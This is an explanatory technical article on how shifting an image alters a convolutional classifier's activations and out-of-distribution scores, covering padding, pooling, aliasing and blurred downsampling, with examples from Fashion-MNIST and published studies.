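# How translating an image changes the activations of a convolutional classifier, and why small shifts can look out of distribution

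## Background: a classifier, its activations and a shifted picture

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns a picture into a label through a long series of small, local calculations. The numbers its units compute along the way are its activations. Much research on these networks concerns how activations change when a picture changes in a way that should not affect the label. The simplest such change is a translation, or shift, which moves the whole picture by some number of pixels.

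*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) is a dataset of 70,000 clothing pictures from the catalogue of the online retailer Zalando. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each with one brightness value between 0 and 255, and belongs to one of ten classes, such as "Shirt". If a shirt is moved three pixels to the right, a person still calls it a shirt. But the shift may change the activations of a network trained on the unmoved pictures, and a detector that compares those activations with the ones recorded in training may flag the picture as abnormal. Marhaba (2022) studied both possibilities on this dataset in *Analysis of CNN Computational Profile Likelihood on Adversarial Attacks and Affine Transformations*, a master's thesis at Polytechnique Montréal. Her experiments are the main evidence below.

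### From pixels to a label

A convolution filter is a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5. The network lays it over one patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it, and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum. The results, arranged by position, form a feature map. In the notation of Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, with f for the input, ψ for the filter and k for the input's channels (one for a grey picture, several for a stack of feature maps), the value at position p is

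[f ⋆ ψ](p) = Σ_q Σ_k f_k(q) ψ_k(q − p)

where q runs over the positions of the input. The weight depends only on q − p, the place of a pixel relative to the filter, so the same weights serve every part of the picture.

A filter of width k fits into a picture of width n at n − k + 1 places, so a 5 by 5 filter turns 28 by 28 pixels into a 24 by 24 map. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten such layers shrink a 240 by 240 image to 200 by 200, discarding 30% of it, all at the edges. Designers often prevent this shrinkage with padding, a frame of zeros around the input. They also choose the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. A stride of 2 skips every other position and halves the width and height of the map.

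After a convolution, most networks apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Pooling then summarises small neighbourhoods. For example, max pooling over 2 by 2 windows with a stride of 2 keeps the largest of each four values. Pooling and strided convolution both reduce the number of positions, which is called downsampling. This can cause aliasing, a distortion that depends on where the remaining positions fall.

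In a small network for the shirt, the first filters might give 24 by 24 maps, which pooling reduces to 12 by 12. A second set of 5 by 5 filters then gives 8 by 8 maps, and another pooling reduces these to 4 by 4. If there are 16 such maps, they hold 256 numbers, which flattening puts into one list. A dense layer follows with, say, 128 units, each of which has its own weight for every entry in the list. A last dense layer computes ten class scores z_1 to z_10, and the softmax function turns each score z_k into a probability, exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all ten classes. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

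Some networks use global average pooling instead of flattening. This replaces each feature map with its mean, so 16 maps yield 16 numbers whatever their size. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, name ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, two widely used photograph classifiers, as examples. In either design, the last layer before the class outputs is called the penultimate layer. Marhaba computed her scores from this layer alone.

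### Moving the picture

Write x(p) for the value of picture x at position p, and t = (u, v) for a shift of u pixels across and v pixels down. The translation operator T_t is then

(T_t x)(p) = x(p − t)

Each point in the shifted image takes its value from the point in the original that moved there, which is why there is a minus sign. On an infinite plane, translating by one vector and then another is the same as translating by their sum, and T_−t exactly undoes T_t.

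Translation is an affine transformation, which sends each point p to Ap + t for some invertible two-by-two matrix A. When A is the identity matrix, the transformation only shifts the picture. Other choices of A can rotate, scale or shear (slant) it. Marhaba tested translations as well as rotations about the centre and the upper left corner. Whole-pixel shifts have an experimental advantage because they only copy brightness values from place to place, whereas most of the other transformations, such as a rotation by ten degrees, require estimating values between the grid points. Her translations move the picture by the same number of pixels along both axes, so a shift of "three" is diagonal and moves 159 of the 784 pixels, about a fifth, out of the frame.

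A real picture has edges, so shifting it pushes some pixels out of the frame and leaves a gap on the opposite side. One option is to wrap the picture round, so that the columns that leave on the right come back on the left. This keeps every pixel value, and the opposite shift restores the original, but some neighbouring pixels are separated. The end of a sleeve, for example, may turn up on the far side of the picture from its arm. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shifted small colour photographs in this way and let the filters wrap round as well. This removed the edges from the calculation, so any departure from a clean shift had to come from the network.

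The more obvious method is to fill the vacated strip with blank pixels. The strip that leaves the frame on the other side is lost, so moving the image three pixels right and then three pixels left does not restore the original. How much of the object is lost depends on the margin around it. Xiao and colleagues trimmed each garment's background, scaled the longer side to 28 pixels and centred the result, so a shirt that is taller than it is wide reaches from the top row to the bottom. Moving it down three pixels cuts off three rows of hem, while moving it sideways may remove only background. Azulay and Weiss avoided such losses by shrinking photographs and placing them inside a larger black frame, with room to move. This created an unnatural border, and in a variant they filled the black area with averages of nearby pixels. A blank strip is less conspicuous in Fashion-MNIST because the background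 is already dark.

A third way to make the pair is to crop two overlapping windows from a larger scene. The strip that enters the shifted picture is then real scenery, so no artificial edge appears, but each window contains a little that the other lacks. This method can't be used on Fashion-MNIST because its images have no surrounding scene.

These choices can affect the results a good deal. When Azulay and Weiss moved photographs by one pixel, the label predicted by one version of ResNet50 changed in 6.1% of cases with windows cut from a larger image and in 20% with the black frame. We can't attribute the whole difference to the frame, because the photographs inside it were also smaller than usual.

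### Equivariance and invariance

Let f be a layer, or a whole network up to some layer. In Cohen and Welling's definition f is equivariant to translation if, for every picture x and every shift t,

f(T_t x) = T'_t f(x)

Shifting the picture and then computing f gives the same result as computing f and then applying T'_t to its output. T'_t may differ from the shift applied to the picture. For example, if a feature map has half the resolution of the picture, a shift of two pixels in the picture corresponds to a shift of one position in the map.

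T'_t has to be specified because, if f never sends two different pictures to the same output, defining T'_t as "recover the picture, shift it, apply f again" always satisfies the equation on the outputs f produces. The equation then places no further constraint on f. For translation, the useful requirement is that T'_t be a plain shift of the feature map, which is what "equivariance" means here. The right operator is less obvious for other transformations. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) discusses a filter that measures how brightness changes from left to right. Turning the picture by 180 degrees turns the filtered picture too, but also changes the sign of its values. A test that expected only the turn would report a large error.

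Invariance is the special case in which T'_t does nothing:

f(T_t x) = f(x)

The coordinates of a picture's brightest pixel are equivariant, since they move with the picture. The sum of its pixel values is invariant if the pixels shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite edge or are all zero.

A classifier needs both equivariance and invariance. Cohen and Welling point out that if the first layer were invariant, later layers could not determine whether the features were in the right arrangement. A collar above a row of buttons would be indistinguishable from a collar below it. Convolutional networks therefore retain information about position through most of their depth and are meant to discard it near the end.

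### Label, structure and training

A shirt is still a shirt when it moves within the image. Cohen and Welling describe this as an approximate symmetry of most perception problems. This symmetry is a property of the task, and it does not constrain what any given network computes.

Geometric invariance, by contrast, is a property of the function the network computes: the response is the same for every picture, familiar or not, under every translation. Azulay and Weiss call such a system fully translation invariant. Their example is a classifier that uses only the power spectrum of the picture, that is, the strength of each spatial frequency without any record of where the pattern lies. Under wrap-round shifts this spectrum stays exactly constant. The invariance is moreover built in, since it holds whatever weights the classifier applies to the spectrum. (A network with all its weights at zero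 is geometrically invariant as well, but only because of those weights.)

Learned invariance is weaker. Suppose a designer uses data augmentation, adding shifted copies of the training pictures to the training set. The network may learn to respond in roughly the same way to a garment and its shifted copy, yet its response to an unfamiliar pattern may still change considerably when the pattern is shifted. Azulay and Weiss call this partial invariance. Schlesinger and colleagues similarly point out that networks trained on transformed inputs of any kind tend toward the symmetry but are not constrained to have it.

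Each of these can occur without the other two. If a network has only dense layers and is trained only on centred garments, the correct label of a shirt stays the same when the shirt moves, but neither the structure nor the training gives any reason to expect a steady response. If the task is instead to say whether the garment lies to the left or right of the middle, an untrained power-spectrum classifier is geometrically invariant even though the correct answer changes with the shift. Learned invariance can occur by itself if the dense network is trained on this left-or-right task with shifted copies that mistakenly keep the original image's label. The network can then learn a nearly constant response to garments like those in its training set, although the correct answer changes and its structure does not guarantee invariance.

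The predicted label is a coarse summary of the activations, so it can stay the same when they change. Suppose that the unmoved shirt receives a score of 5 for "Shirt" and 2 for "Coat", with the other classes far behind. The softmax probability of "Shirt" is about 95%. If the scores after the shift are 3 and 2.5, the probability falls to about 62%, but the label is still "Shirt". The penultimate layer has even more room to change. In the small network above, a linear map turns its 128 activations into ten class scores, so the activations can vary in at least 118 independent directions without altering any score, within the limit that ReLU outputs cannot be negative.

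If one layer's output stays constant under a shift, so does everything computed from it, as *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) notes. But a prediction can be invariant even when the layers before it are not, so an unchanged label is poor evidence of unchanged activations. Marhaba similarly observes that, on unfamiliar inputs, the network sometimes reaches the correct prediction by a different computational path.

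### What "out of distribution" means

Researchers use this phrase both for a fact about where a picture came from and for the verdict of a detector.

When "out of distribution" describes where a picture came from, it presupposes a probability distribution that generated the training pictures. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) uses a strict definition, in which a picture x is out of distribution if its probability density p(x) under the training distribution is zero, so the process that generated the training pictures could not have produced it. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on text data, relaxes the condition to p(x) < ε for some small threshold ε. Neither definition involves a classifier. Nobody knows p for photographs or clothing pictures, so nobody can directly check whether such a picture meets either definition.

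A detector assigns each picture a score and calls the picture out of distribution if the score exceeds a threshold (or falls below it, if low scores mean unusual). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that it has become common to take the score from a classifier trained on the normal data, using its uncertainty, its features or its class scores before the softmax. *DSDE* (2024) treats the decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the picture came from the training distribution, and the designer sets the threshold so that the test wrongly rejects a chosen share of normal pictures. This share is often 5%, in which case the detector flags about 500 of every 10,000 normal pictures.

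So the two uses can conflict for the same picture. The verdict also depends on the network, the layer and the threshold. Two networks trained on the same pictures of clothes may give different verdicts on one picture of a shirt, even though the picture's origin hasn't changed.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that the term's ambiguity leads people to overrate their progress. They separate four types of out-of-distribution data, and shifted pictures fit the type they call transformed distributions. Shifted pictures also fit what *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) calls distribution shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of each label given the picture does not.

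Marhaba calls a picture "out of distribution" when its surprise score exceeds a threshold she sets. The score measures how unusual the picture's activations are for the class the network predicts. She defines a separate count for pictures whose scores exceed the threshold even though the network labels them correctly.

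## How a shift passes through convolution, image borders and the final layers

Shifting an image shifts the first feature maps in almost the same way. The effect is different at the edges of the maps and where the network converts them into a vector.

### Convolution without borders

Suppose first that the picture extends without limit in every direction. Shift the input f by t and apply the filter ψ:

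[(T_t f) ⋆ ψ](p) = Σ_q Σ_k f_k(q − t) ψ_k(q − p)

Now write r for q − t, so that q = r + t:

[(T_t f) ⋆ ψ](p) = Σ_r Σ_k f_k(r) ψ_k(r − (p − t)) = [f ⋆ ψ](p − t)

The last expression is the original feature map evaluated at p − t, which is that map shifted by t. Convolution is therefore equivariant to translation for any image and any weights.

The proof relies on the weight depending only on q − p, and on the sum running over all positions, so that replacing q by r + t leaves nothing out. A locally connected network lacks the first property. It has small filters like a convolutional network, but it uses separate weights at each position, so shifting its input generally changes the output map instead of only moving it. Ordinary convolutional networks have the first property but lack the second, because their input images have borders.

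Adding a bias and applying ReLU preserve the shift because both operations treat each value separately and in the same way at every position. Applying ReLU to f(p − t) therefore gives ReLU(f) at p − t. The next convolution then receives a shifted input, and the same argument applies through any number of layers. Many networks also contain normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard mean and spread and then usually apply a learned scale and offset. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) proves that these layers preserve whole-pixel shifts if the learned scale and offset do not vary with position. Strided convolution and pooling skip positions, so they preserve only some shifts.

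In this ideal case, moving the shirt produces the same values in each feature map, but at different positions. Because each unit has a fixed position, its activation will usually change.

### What happens at the border

A filter that extends past the edge of a real image has no pixels to multiply there. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, counted how many filter placements cover each pixel. In a row of 28 pixels with a filter five pixels wide, five placements cover a pixel in the middle. Without padding, only one covers the end pixel, two cover its neighbour, and so on up to five for the fifth pixel. With the usual padding of two zeros at each end, which keeps the map at 28 values, three placements cover the end pixel. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so in an unpadded image a corner pixel contributes to one value of the map and a central pixel to 25.

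Every pixel gets its full five placements if the row wraps around or if each end is padded with four zeros instead of two. The extra zeros increase the map's length to 32 values.

Missing filter placements can reveal where an object is. For example, a filter three pixels wide with weights (0, 0, 1) copies the pixel to the right of its centre, so the map's value at p is the pixel at p + 1. If the only bright pixel in a row is the first one, its copy would land at position 0, outside the map, so the whole map is zero. If the only bright pixel is the last one, its copy lands inside the map. The two rows still differ after global max pooling, which keeps the largest value of a map but not its position. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with one 5 by 5 filter, zero padding, ReLU and global max pooling to report whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right of a picture. The patch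 was identical in both classes, and the network made no errors.

That network learned position because position was its task. In a second experiment the task was to say whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one, in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. In all the training pictures, red-left pairs were near the top and green-left pairs near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and another swapped it. A network whose response did not depend on position would do equally well on both. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a four-layer convolutional network ten times for each treatment of the border, with these average accuracies:

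| Treatment of the border | Heights as in training | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, map keeps its size | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-round padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Zero padding, map grows | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The unpadded network evidently classified images by how high the blocks were and almost ignored the order of the colours. The network with the usual zero padding did nearly as badly. Each of the two treatments that use every pixel equally often was as accurate on one test set as on the other, although wrap-round padding was the less accurate of the two. Kayhan and van Gemert attribute its lower accuracy to the new content that wrapping creates at the edges. It probably also matters that, when the left and right edges are joined, a red block to the left of a green one is also to its right.

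Each 3 by 3 layer with zero padding carries border effects one position further inward, so in a 28 by 28 map they reach the centre after 14 layers, or sooner if the network downsamples on the way. To test how far they extend in practice, Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs in the top left or bottom right of a black square, then surrounded the square with a black frame up to 512 pixels wide. ResNet-18, a photograph classifier of moderate depth, could still learn to tell the two locations apart with a frame of 128 pixels. Such networks usually receive 224 by 224 images, in which no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so border effects could reach any part of the image. A network whose units each depend on a region of only 33 by 33 pixels could not tell the locations apart far from the border, as expected if the location information comes from the border.

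In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) looked for position information in networks trained only to classify photographs. They froze the weights of two such networks, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained a single 3 by 3 convolution on their feature maps to produce the same image for every input, one that brightens steadily from left to right. The added layer had no padding, so it could succeed only if the feature maps already differed systematically from left to right.

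The activations did contain information about position. The rank correlation between the output and the target, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation, was 0.01 when the added layer took raw pixels as input, 0.74 with VGG16 activations and 0.93 with ResNet-152 activations. On completely black pictures, the correlations were 0.75 for VGG16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152. A black picture has no content from which to infer position, and convolution without padding would give every position the same value, so the information must come from the padding. The first layer turns a blank area into a constant, which the bias can make positive. The next layer surrounds this constant with zeros, which creates an edge that was not in the picture.

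Position was also easier to read from deeper layers. The correlations for VGG16's five successive blocks were 0.10, 0.34, 0.47, 0.61 and 0.66. Part of the rise may come from the number of maps, which grows from 64 to 512, but the last two blocks both have 512 maps and the correlation was still higher for the last one. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), also reports more information about absolute position in deeper layers. These results go against the common view that a classifier gradually loses information about position.

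Islam and colleagues conclude that zero padding is the main source of this information. When they removed it from VGG16, the correlation on photographs fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Yet in Kayhan and van Gemert's red-and-green test, the network without padding depended on position most. The two results are compatible because the experiments differ. Islam and colleagues removed padding from a network that had been trained with it, which doesn't show what the network would have learned without it. They also read position from the map itself, where the border of zeros is an obvious cue to position. Kayhan and van Gemert trained their networks without padding, so the networks could learn filters whose responses disappear at one edge of the image.

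Border handling causes some of the label changes seen under ordinary shifts. Kayhan and van Gemert trained four ResNets on part of ImageNet and compared the labels each gave to the same picture under two random diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. With the usual zero padding, ResNet-34 gave the same label in 87.6% of pairs. Letting the feature maps grow raised this to 90.1%. Across the four networks, the change removed between a tenth and a fifth of the disagreements, so most of them have other causes, including downsampling.

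If a shift pushes part of the object out of the frame, no form of padding can keep the activations that depended on that part from changing.

### From feature maps to a list of numbers

Suppose shifting the image shifts the last feature map without otherwise changing it. The effect on the class scores then depends heavily on whether the network flattens this map or applies global average pooling.

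For simplicity, take a single map with one row of values f_1 to f_n. A dense unit on the flattened map has a weight w_i for each position and, before ReLU, outputs

a = b + Σ_i w_i f_i

where b is its bias. If the map moves one position to the right, the value at position i becomes f_(i−1), with f_0 standing for whatever enters at the left edge. The output changes by

a' − a = Σ_i w_i (f_(i−1) − f_i)

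Nothing in the network's structure makes this sum zero, because the weights are separate numbers that training sets independently. If the shift wraps around, we can group the terms by map value instead of by weight and write the change as Σ_i f_i (w_(i+1) − w_i), where w_(n+1) means w_1. This is zero for every possible map only if all the weights are equal, in which case the unit adds up the map and multiplies by a constant.

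Global average pooling does this by design. It outputs m = (1/n) Σ_i f_i, and after the shift almost all the terms cancel:

m' − m = (f_0 − f_n) / n

Only the value that enters at one edge and the value that leaves at the other remain. The change is exactly zero if the map wraps around, or if both values are zero because the object is away from the edges and the background produces no activation.

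As an example, let a row of eight pixels contain a small bright object: 0 0 4 6 6 0 0 0. A filter of width two with weights (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, which gives 0 4 2 0 −6 0 0, and ReLU turns the −6 into 0. Let the dense unit have the weights 0.5, 1, −1, 2, 0, −0.5 and 1 and no bias. Moving the object to the right, with blank pixels filling the gap, has the following effect:

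| Shift in pixels | Feature map after ReLU | Dense unit | Global average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 4 2 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0 0 4 2 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 4 2 0 0 | 8 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 4 | 4 | 0.57 |

For the first step, the formula gives 1·(0 − 4) − 1·(4 − 2) + 2·(2 − 0) = −2, which matches the fall from 2 to 0. At this step, the convolution's output values have moved without changing, but the dense unit's output changes because it multiplies those values by different weights. The average stays constant until the shift of five pixels pushes most of the object out of the row.

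In the small network described earlier, each of the 128 dense units has 256 weights of this kind, 16 for each of the 16 maps. The units' outputs are the penultimate activations, so the change directly affects a surprise score computed from this layer. A unit's output changes less if its neighbouring weights are similar, but the network would have to learn that similarity in training.

In a network with global average pooling, the penultimate activations are averages over each feature map, so shifting the image changes them much less. They still change when the object crosses the image edge, when padding alters the maps, or when downsampling prevents the maps from shifting cleanly with the image.

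Equivariant convolutions can fail to bring any benefit when a dense readout follows them. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a setting in which a convolutional network without pooling makes the same predictions as a locally connected network, so sharing weights between positions does not affect the predictions.

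Several conditions have to hold. The number of channels (feature maps) must grow to infinity in every hidden layer. The weights must have independent normal distributions before training. The predictions must be fully Bayesian, averaging over all settings of the weights in proportion to how well they explain the training data, instead of coming from one trained network. The network must flatten its last feature maps, or read a single position from them, without pooling over positions.

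Under these conditions the network's outputs follow a Gaussian process, so a covariance for each pair of pictures determines all its predictions. Without pooling, this covariance depends only on how the two pictures compare at matching positions. Weight sharing has no effect on it, because sharing changes only the covariances between different positions. A shirt and its shifted copy therefore count as similar only to the extent that pixels in the same place agree. Global average pooling includes the covariances between different positions, which makes predictions invariant to translation apart from edge effects.

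The result holds in the limit of infinitely many channels, so it doesn't describe a network with a few dozen. Novak and colleagues also trained finite networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the accuracy of these networks often approached that of the infinite limit as the number of channels grew. But the best convolutional networks clearly outperformed the limit, especially those with ReLU and a large learning rate, while locally connected networks had no such advantage. Novak and colleagues conjecture that equivariance helps these finite convolutional networks. Still, the theorem shows that equivariance in the hidden layers is not enough to establish that a flattened network favours similar outputs for shifted copies of an image.

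### Measurements of activation change by depth

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) measured these effects in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, soon after convolutional networks became the standard image classifiers. They used an eight-layer network that flattens its last feature maps into 9,216 numbers and passes them through two dense layers before the class outputs. They shifted five photographs vertically by varying amounts and computed the Euclidean distance between the activations for the original and shifted images, both in the first layer and in layer 7, the penultimate one.

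Small shifts changed the first layer's activations greatly. The effect on layer 7, the penultimate layer, was smaller, and the distance between its activations for the original and shifted images grew almost in proportion to the shift. The probability of the correct class hardly changed, even as the layer 7 activations kept drifting. This pattern is informative, though it comes from only five images.

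The large first-layer change in Zeiler and Fergus's curve is expected from the proof and doesn't indicate that the layer responds erratically. Euclidean distance compares each unit with itself, so a map that has only moved counts as changed. In the numerical example above, the distance between the feature map and its copy one position to the right is √24, or about 4.9, while the distance between the same map and a map of zeros is only √20, or about 4.5. A perfectly equivariant response to a one-pixel shift therefore counts as a bigger change than erasing the object.

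A better test of equivariance is to predict the new activations from the old. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, did this for AlexNet. For each transformation of the picture, they learned a linear map meant to undo its effect on one layer's activations, then let the remaining layers classify the result. Turning pictures upside down raised AlexNet's error rate from 43% to 75%. A learned correction after the first convolutional layer brought it back to 43%, and one after the fifth brought it to 51%. The early activations therefore changed in a simple, reversible way, and the deeper ones somewhat less so.

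Lenc and Vedaldi also counted the feature maps that stayed approximately the same when the image was flipped. For left-right flips, the share rose from 54% in the first layer to nearly 100% in the fifth, though not steadily. For upside-down flips, it fell from 55% to 18%. Depth alone evidently does not make a network invariant to every transformation, and they attribute the difference to what the network had learned. They did not run these tests on translations. They say only that convolutional representations are equivariant to translation apart from boundary and sampling effects, which are the effects that matter here.

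In *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018) shifted photographs horizontally and vertically by increasing amounts, and also applied rotations, zooms, noise and other changes. They passed the images to AlexNet and a ResNet and recorded accuracy and softmax probabilities for each class. Both networks' predictions were stable up to a threshold that depended on the class and the transformation, and unstable beyond it. Bunne and colleagues call the behaviour below the threshold invariant, but they did not examine hidden layers, so the thresholds describe only the stability of the predictions.

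*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measures equivariance and invariance separately by comparing a layer's feature maps for original and transformed images. It searches for weighted combinations of positions in the first set of maps that correlate with combinations in the second. The equivariance score is the average correlation. The invariance score is high only if the correlation is high and the matching combinations also give similar weights to the same positions. Both scores range from 0 to 1. As a check, the researchers shifted, scaled and rotated feature maps directly. The equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply, and random maps scored near zero on both.

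In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, equivariance fell with depth from about 0.95, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Shifting the image therefore changed the deepest layer's activations less than the first layer's, but still changed them considerably. Both scores settled within the first ten passes through the training data. In a larger network, ResNet-101, tested on ordinary photographs, equivariance also fell with depth, from 0.94 to 0.51, and invariance reached only 0.14 by the last layer.

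These figures do not isolate translation, because Lin and colleagues combined shifts of up to 5% of the image's width, less than two pixels in CIFAR-100, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and changes of scale. The rotations may account for some of the decline. Rotation, unlike a pure shift, can move information between channels as well as between positions, because a rotated edge can activate a different filter. Schlesinger and colleagues found that this movement between channels lowers the SEIS equivariance score even in networks built to be exactly equivariant to rotation.

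Schlesinger and colleagues propose a test that avoids the problem. They use a measure called centered kernel alignment to compare the pattern of similarities among a batch of images' activations before and after the transformation. If the transformation only rearranges or rotates the activations, the pattern is unchanged and the measure equals 1, so a lower value rules out exact equivariance of this kind. A wrap-round shift of a feature map is such a rearrangement, so the test should suit shifts, but their image experiments focus on 90-degree rotations.

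Vision transformers lack the structure that the proof relies on, so shifting the image generally does not just shift their activations. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, 16 by 16 pixels in the common ViT-B/16, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then usually adds a learned list that depends on the patch's position, as *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) describes. A shift of three pixels changes the contents of the patches. A shift of 16 pixels moves the contents intact from one patch to the next, but the model then adds a different positional list to them.

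Lin and colleagues' scores fit this description. In ViT-B/16, equivariance began at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 in the middle layers and ended at 0.47, while invariance stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 throughout. Removing the positional lists lowered average equivariance from 0.56 to 0.47, even though it should make the network less dependent on position. But Lin and colleagues removed them only after training, so the network was running without an input that its weights had come to depend on. A transformer trained without positional lists could behave quite differently.

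## Downsampling and the one-pixel shift

If an image had no edges, shifting it would shift the feature maps of a stack of convolutions by the same amount. But most classifiers also downsample their feature maps several times, discarding some positions to save computation and let later filters cover more of the image. After downsampling, a one-pixel shift in the image can change the values in a feature map as well as their positions.

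### Which shifts survive a stride

Let D_s be the operation that keeps every s-th position of a map, so that (D_s f)(p) = f(sp). If the map shifts by t before this step, the output becomes

(D_s T_t f)(p) = f(sp − t)

If t = sm for some integer m, the new output is f(sp − sm) = f(s(p − m)), which is the old output moved by m positions. If t is not a multiple of s, every value in the new output comes from a position that the old output skipped, so in general the old output doesn't determine these values.

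The strides of successive layers multiply, so the small network described earlier, which pools twice with a stride of 2, has a total stride of 4. A shift of four pixels moves the first pooled map by two positions and the second by one. A shift of two pixels moves the first map by one position, which is only half the stride of the second pooling, so the values in the second map can change instead of just moving. Apart from border effects, exact equivariance therefore holds only for shifts that are multiples of 4 in both directions, or one in 16 of all whole-pixel shifts. With five such poolings, the total stride is 32 and the share falls to one in 1,024.

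Zhang measured this loss in VGG13, a network with five poolings, on the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10. For every possible wrap-around shift, he compared each layer's response to the shifted image with a shifted copy of its response to the original. The two matched exactly in all layers before the first pooling. After it, they matched exactly only for shifts that were a multiple of 2 pixels, and each further pooling doubled that number. After the fifth pooling it is 32, the full width of the image, so the network's structure no longer guarantees a match for any shift that changes the image.

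The change can still be small. If a map varies slowly, the skipped values are close to the kept ones.

### The sampling theorem and aliasing

We can write any row of values as a constant plus a sum of waves of different frequencies, measured in cycles per position. Smooth shading needs only low frequencies, while sharp edges and fine stripes need high ones. The highest-frequency wave a row can contain is 1, −1, 1, −1, which completes half a cycle per position.

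According to the sampling theorem, samples determine a signal if all its frequencies are below half the sampling rate. Keeping every second position halves the sampling rate, so the frequency limit drops from half a cycle to a quarter of a cycle per original position. If a map stays below the new limit, we can calculate the odd positions from the even ones. Both sets then describe the same curve, and a one-pixel shift moves that curve by half a position in the smaller map without otherwise changing it.

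Above the limit, a fast wave has the same samples as a slower one, which is called aliasing. Zhang mentions a wheel in a film that seems to turn backwards because the camera records too few frames per second. In a feature map, keeping the even positions of 1, −1, 1, −1 gives 1, 1, but shifting the pattern by one position first gives −1, −1. Downsampling has turned stripes that average zero into a uniform value whose sign depends on where the samples fall.

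This alternating wave also determines how the global average changes. For a row of even length, let S be the sum of all the values and A the alternating sum x(0) − x(1) + x(2) − x(3) + …. The even positions add up to (S + A)/2 and the odd positions to (S − A)/2. A one-pixel wrap-round shift swaps these two sums, so the sum of the kept values changes by A. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) derives a more general version of this relation for all frequencies. Because the sum changes, global average pooling at the end of the network can't remove the effect of the shift, as it would if the shift only moved the activations without changing their values.

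### A pooling example

Zhang illustrates the problem with the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max pooling takes the larger value of each pair and gives 0 1 0 1. If the row moves by one position and wraps round, it becomes 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1. Now each pair contains a one, so max pooling gives 1 1 1 1. The global average of the pooled output doubles from 0.5 to 1.

Zhang separates max pooling with a stride of 2 into two operations. The first takes the maximum of each value and its right-hand neighbour at every position, giving 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. The second keeps every other value. The first operation is equivariant, but the second is not. Counting from 0, the even positions of this intermediate row are 0 1 0 1 and the odd positions are 1 1 1 1.

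His remedy is to blur the intermediate row before subsampling it. With the weights [1, 2, 1]/4, each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour:

| Step | Even positions | Odd positions | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, then subsample | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Maximum, blur, then subsample | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

The averages are equal because the blur removes the alternating wave from any map. Applied to that wave, the blur's weights give −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. A is then zero, so the even and odd positions have the same sum.

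So the blur makes the two global averages equal at this layer, but the outputs are still not shifted copies of each other. A dense unit that reads only the first position would receive 0.5 in one case and 0.75 in the other. The averages can also differ again after the next layer. If that layer subtracts 0.75 and applies ReLU, the outputs become 0 0.25 0 0.25 and 0 0 0 0, with averages of 0.125 and 0.

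Some of the difference remains because the intermediate row repeats every four positions, so its frequency is exactly at the new limit of a quarter of a cycle per position. The blur only halves the strength of this wave. An ideal filter would remove it, making both outputs 0.75 throughout, but that would also remove the stripes.

### Blurred pooling

Zhang's method, BlurPool, blurs activations before subsampling them in every common kind of downsampling layer. For a strided convolution, the network computes the convolution at every position, applies ReLU, blurs the result and then subsamples. Average pooling is already a blur with equal weights, and Zhang replaces it with a smoother filter. The blur weights are fixed, so the method adds no learned parameters.

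To test it he used a measure called consistency, the share of cases in which a network gives two randomly shifted versions of the same picture the same label. In symbols, it is the probability that

argmax_k P(k | T_t x) = argmax_k P(k | T_t' x)

for a random picture x and random shifts t and t'. Some later researchers compare the original with one shifted copy instead. Consistency doesn't measure correctness, since a network that labels everything "Shirt" scores 100%. It also ignores changes in the activations that leave the label alone, and these are the changes that a surprise score can register. Figures from different experiments are hard to compare because they depend on the range of shifts and the treatment of the edges.

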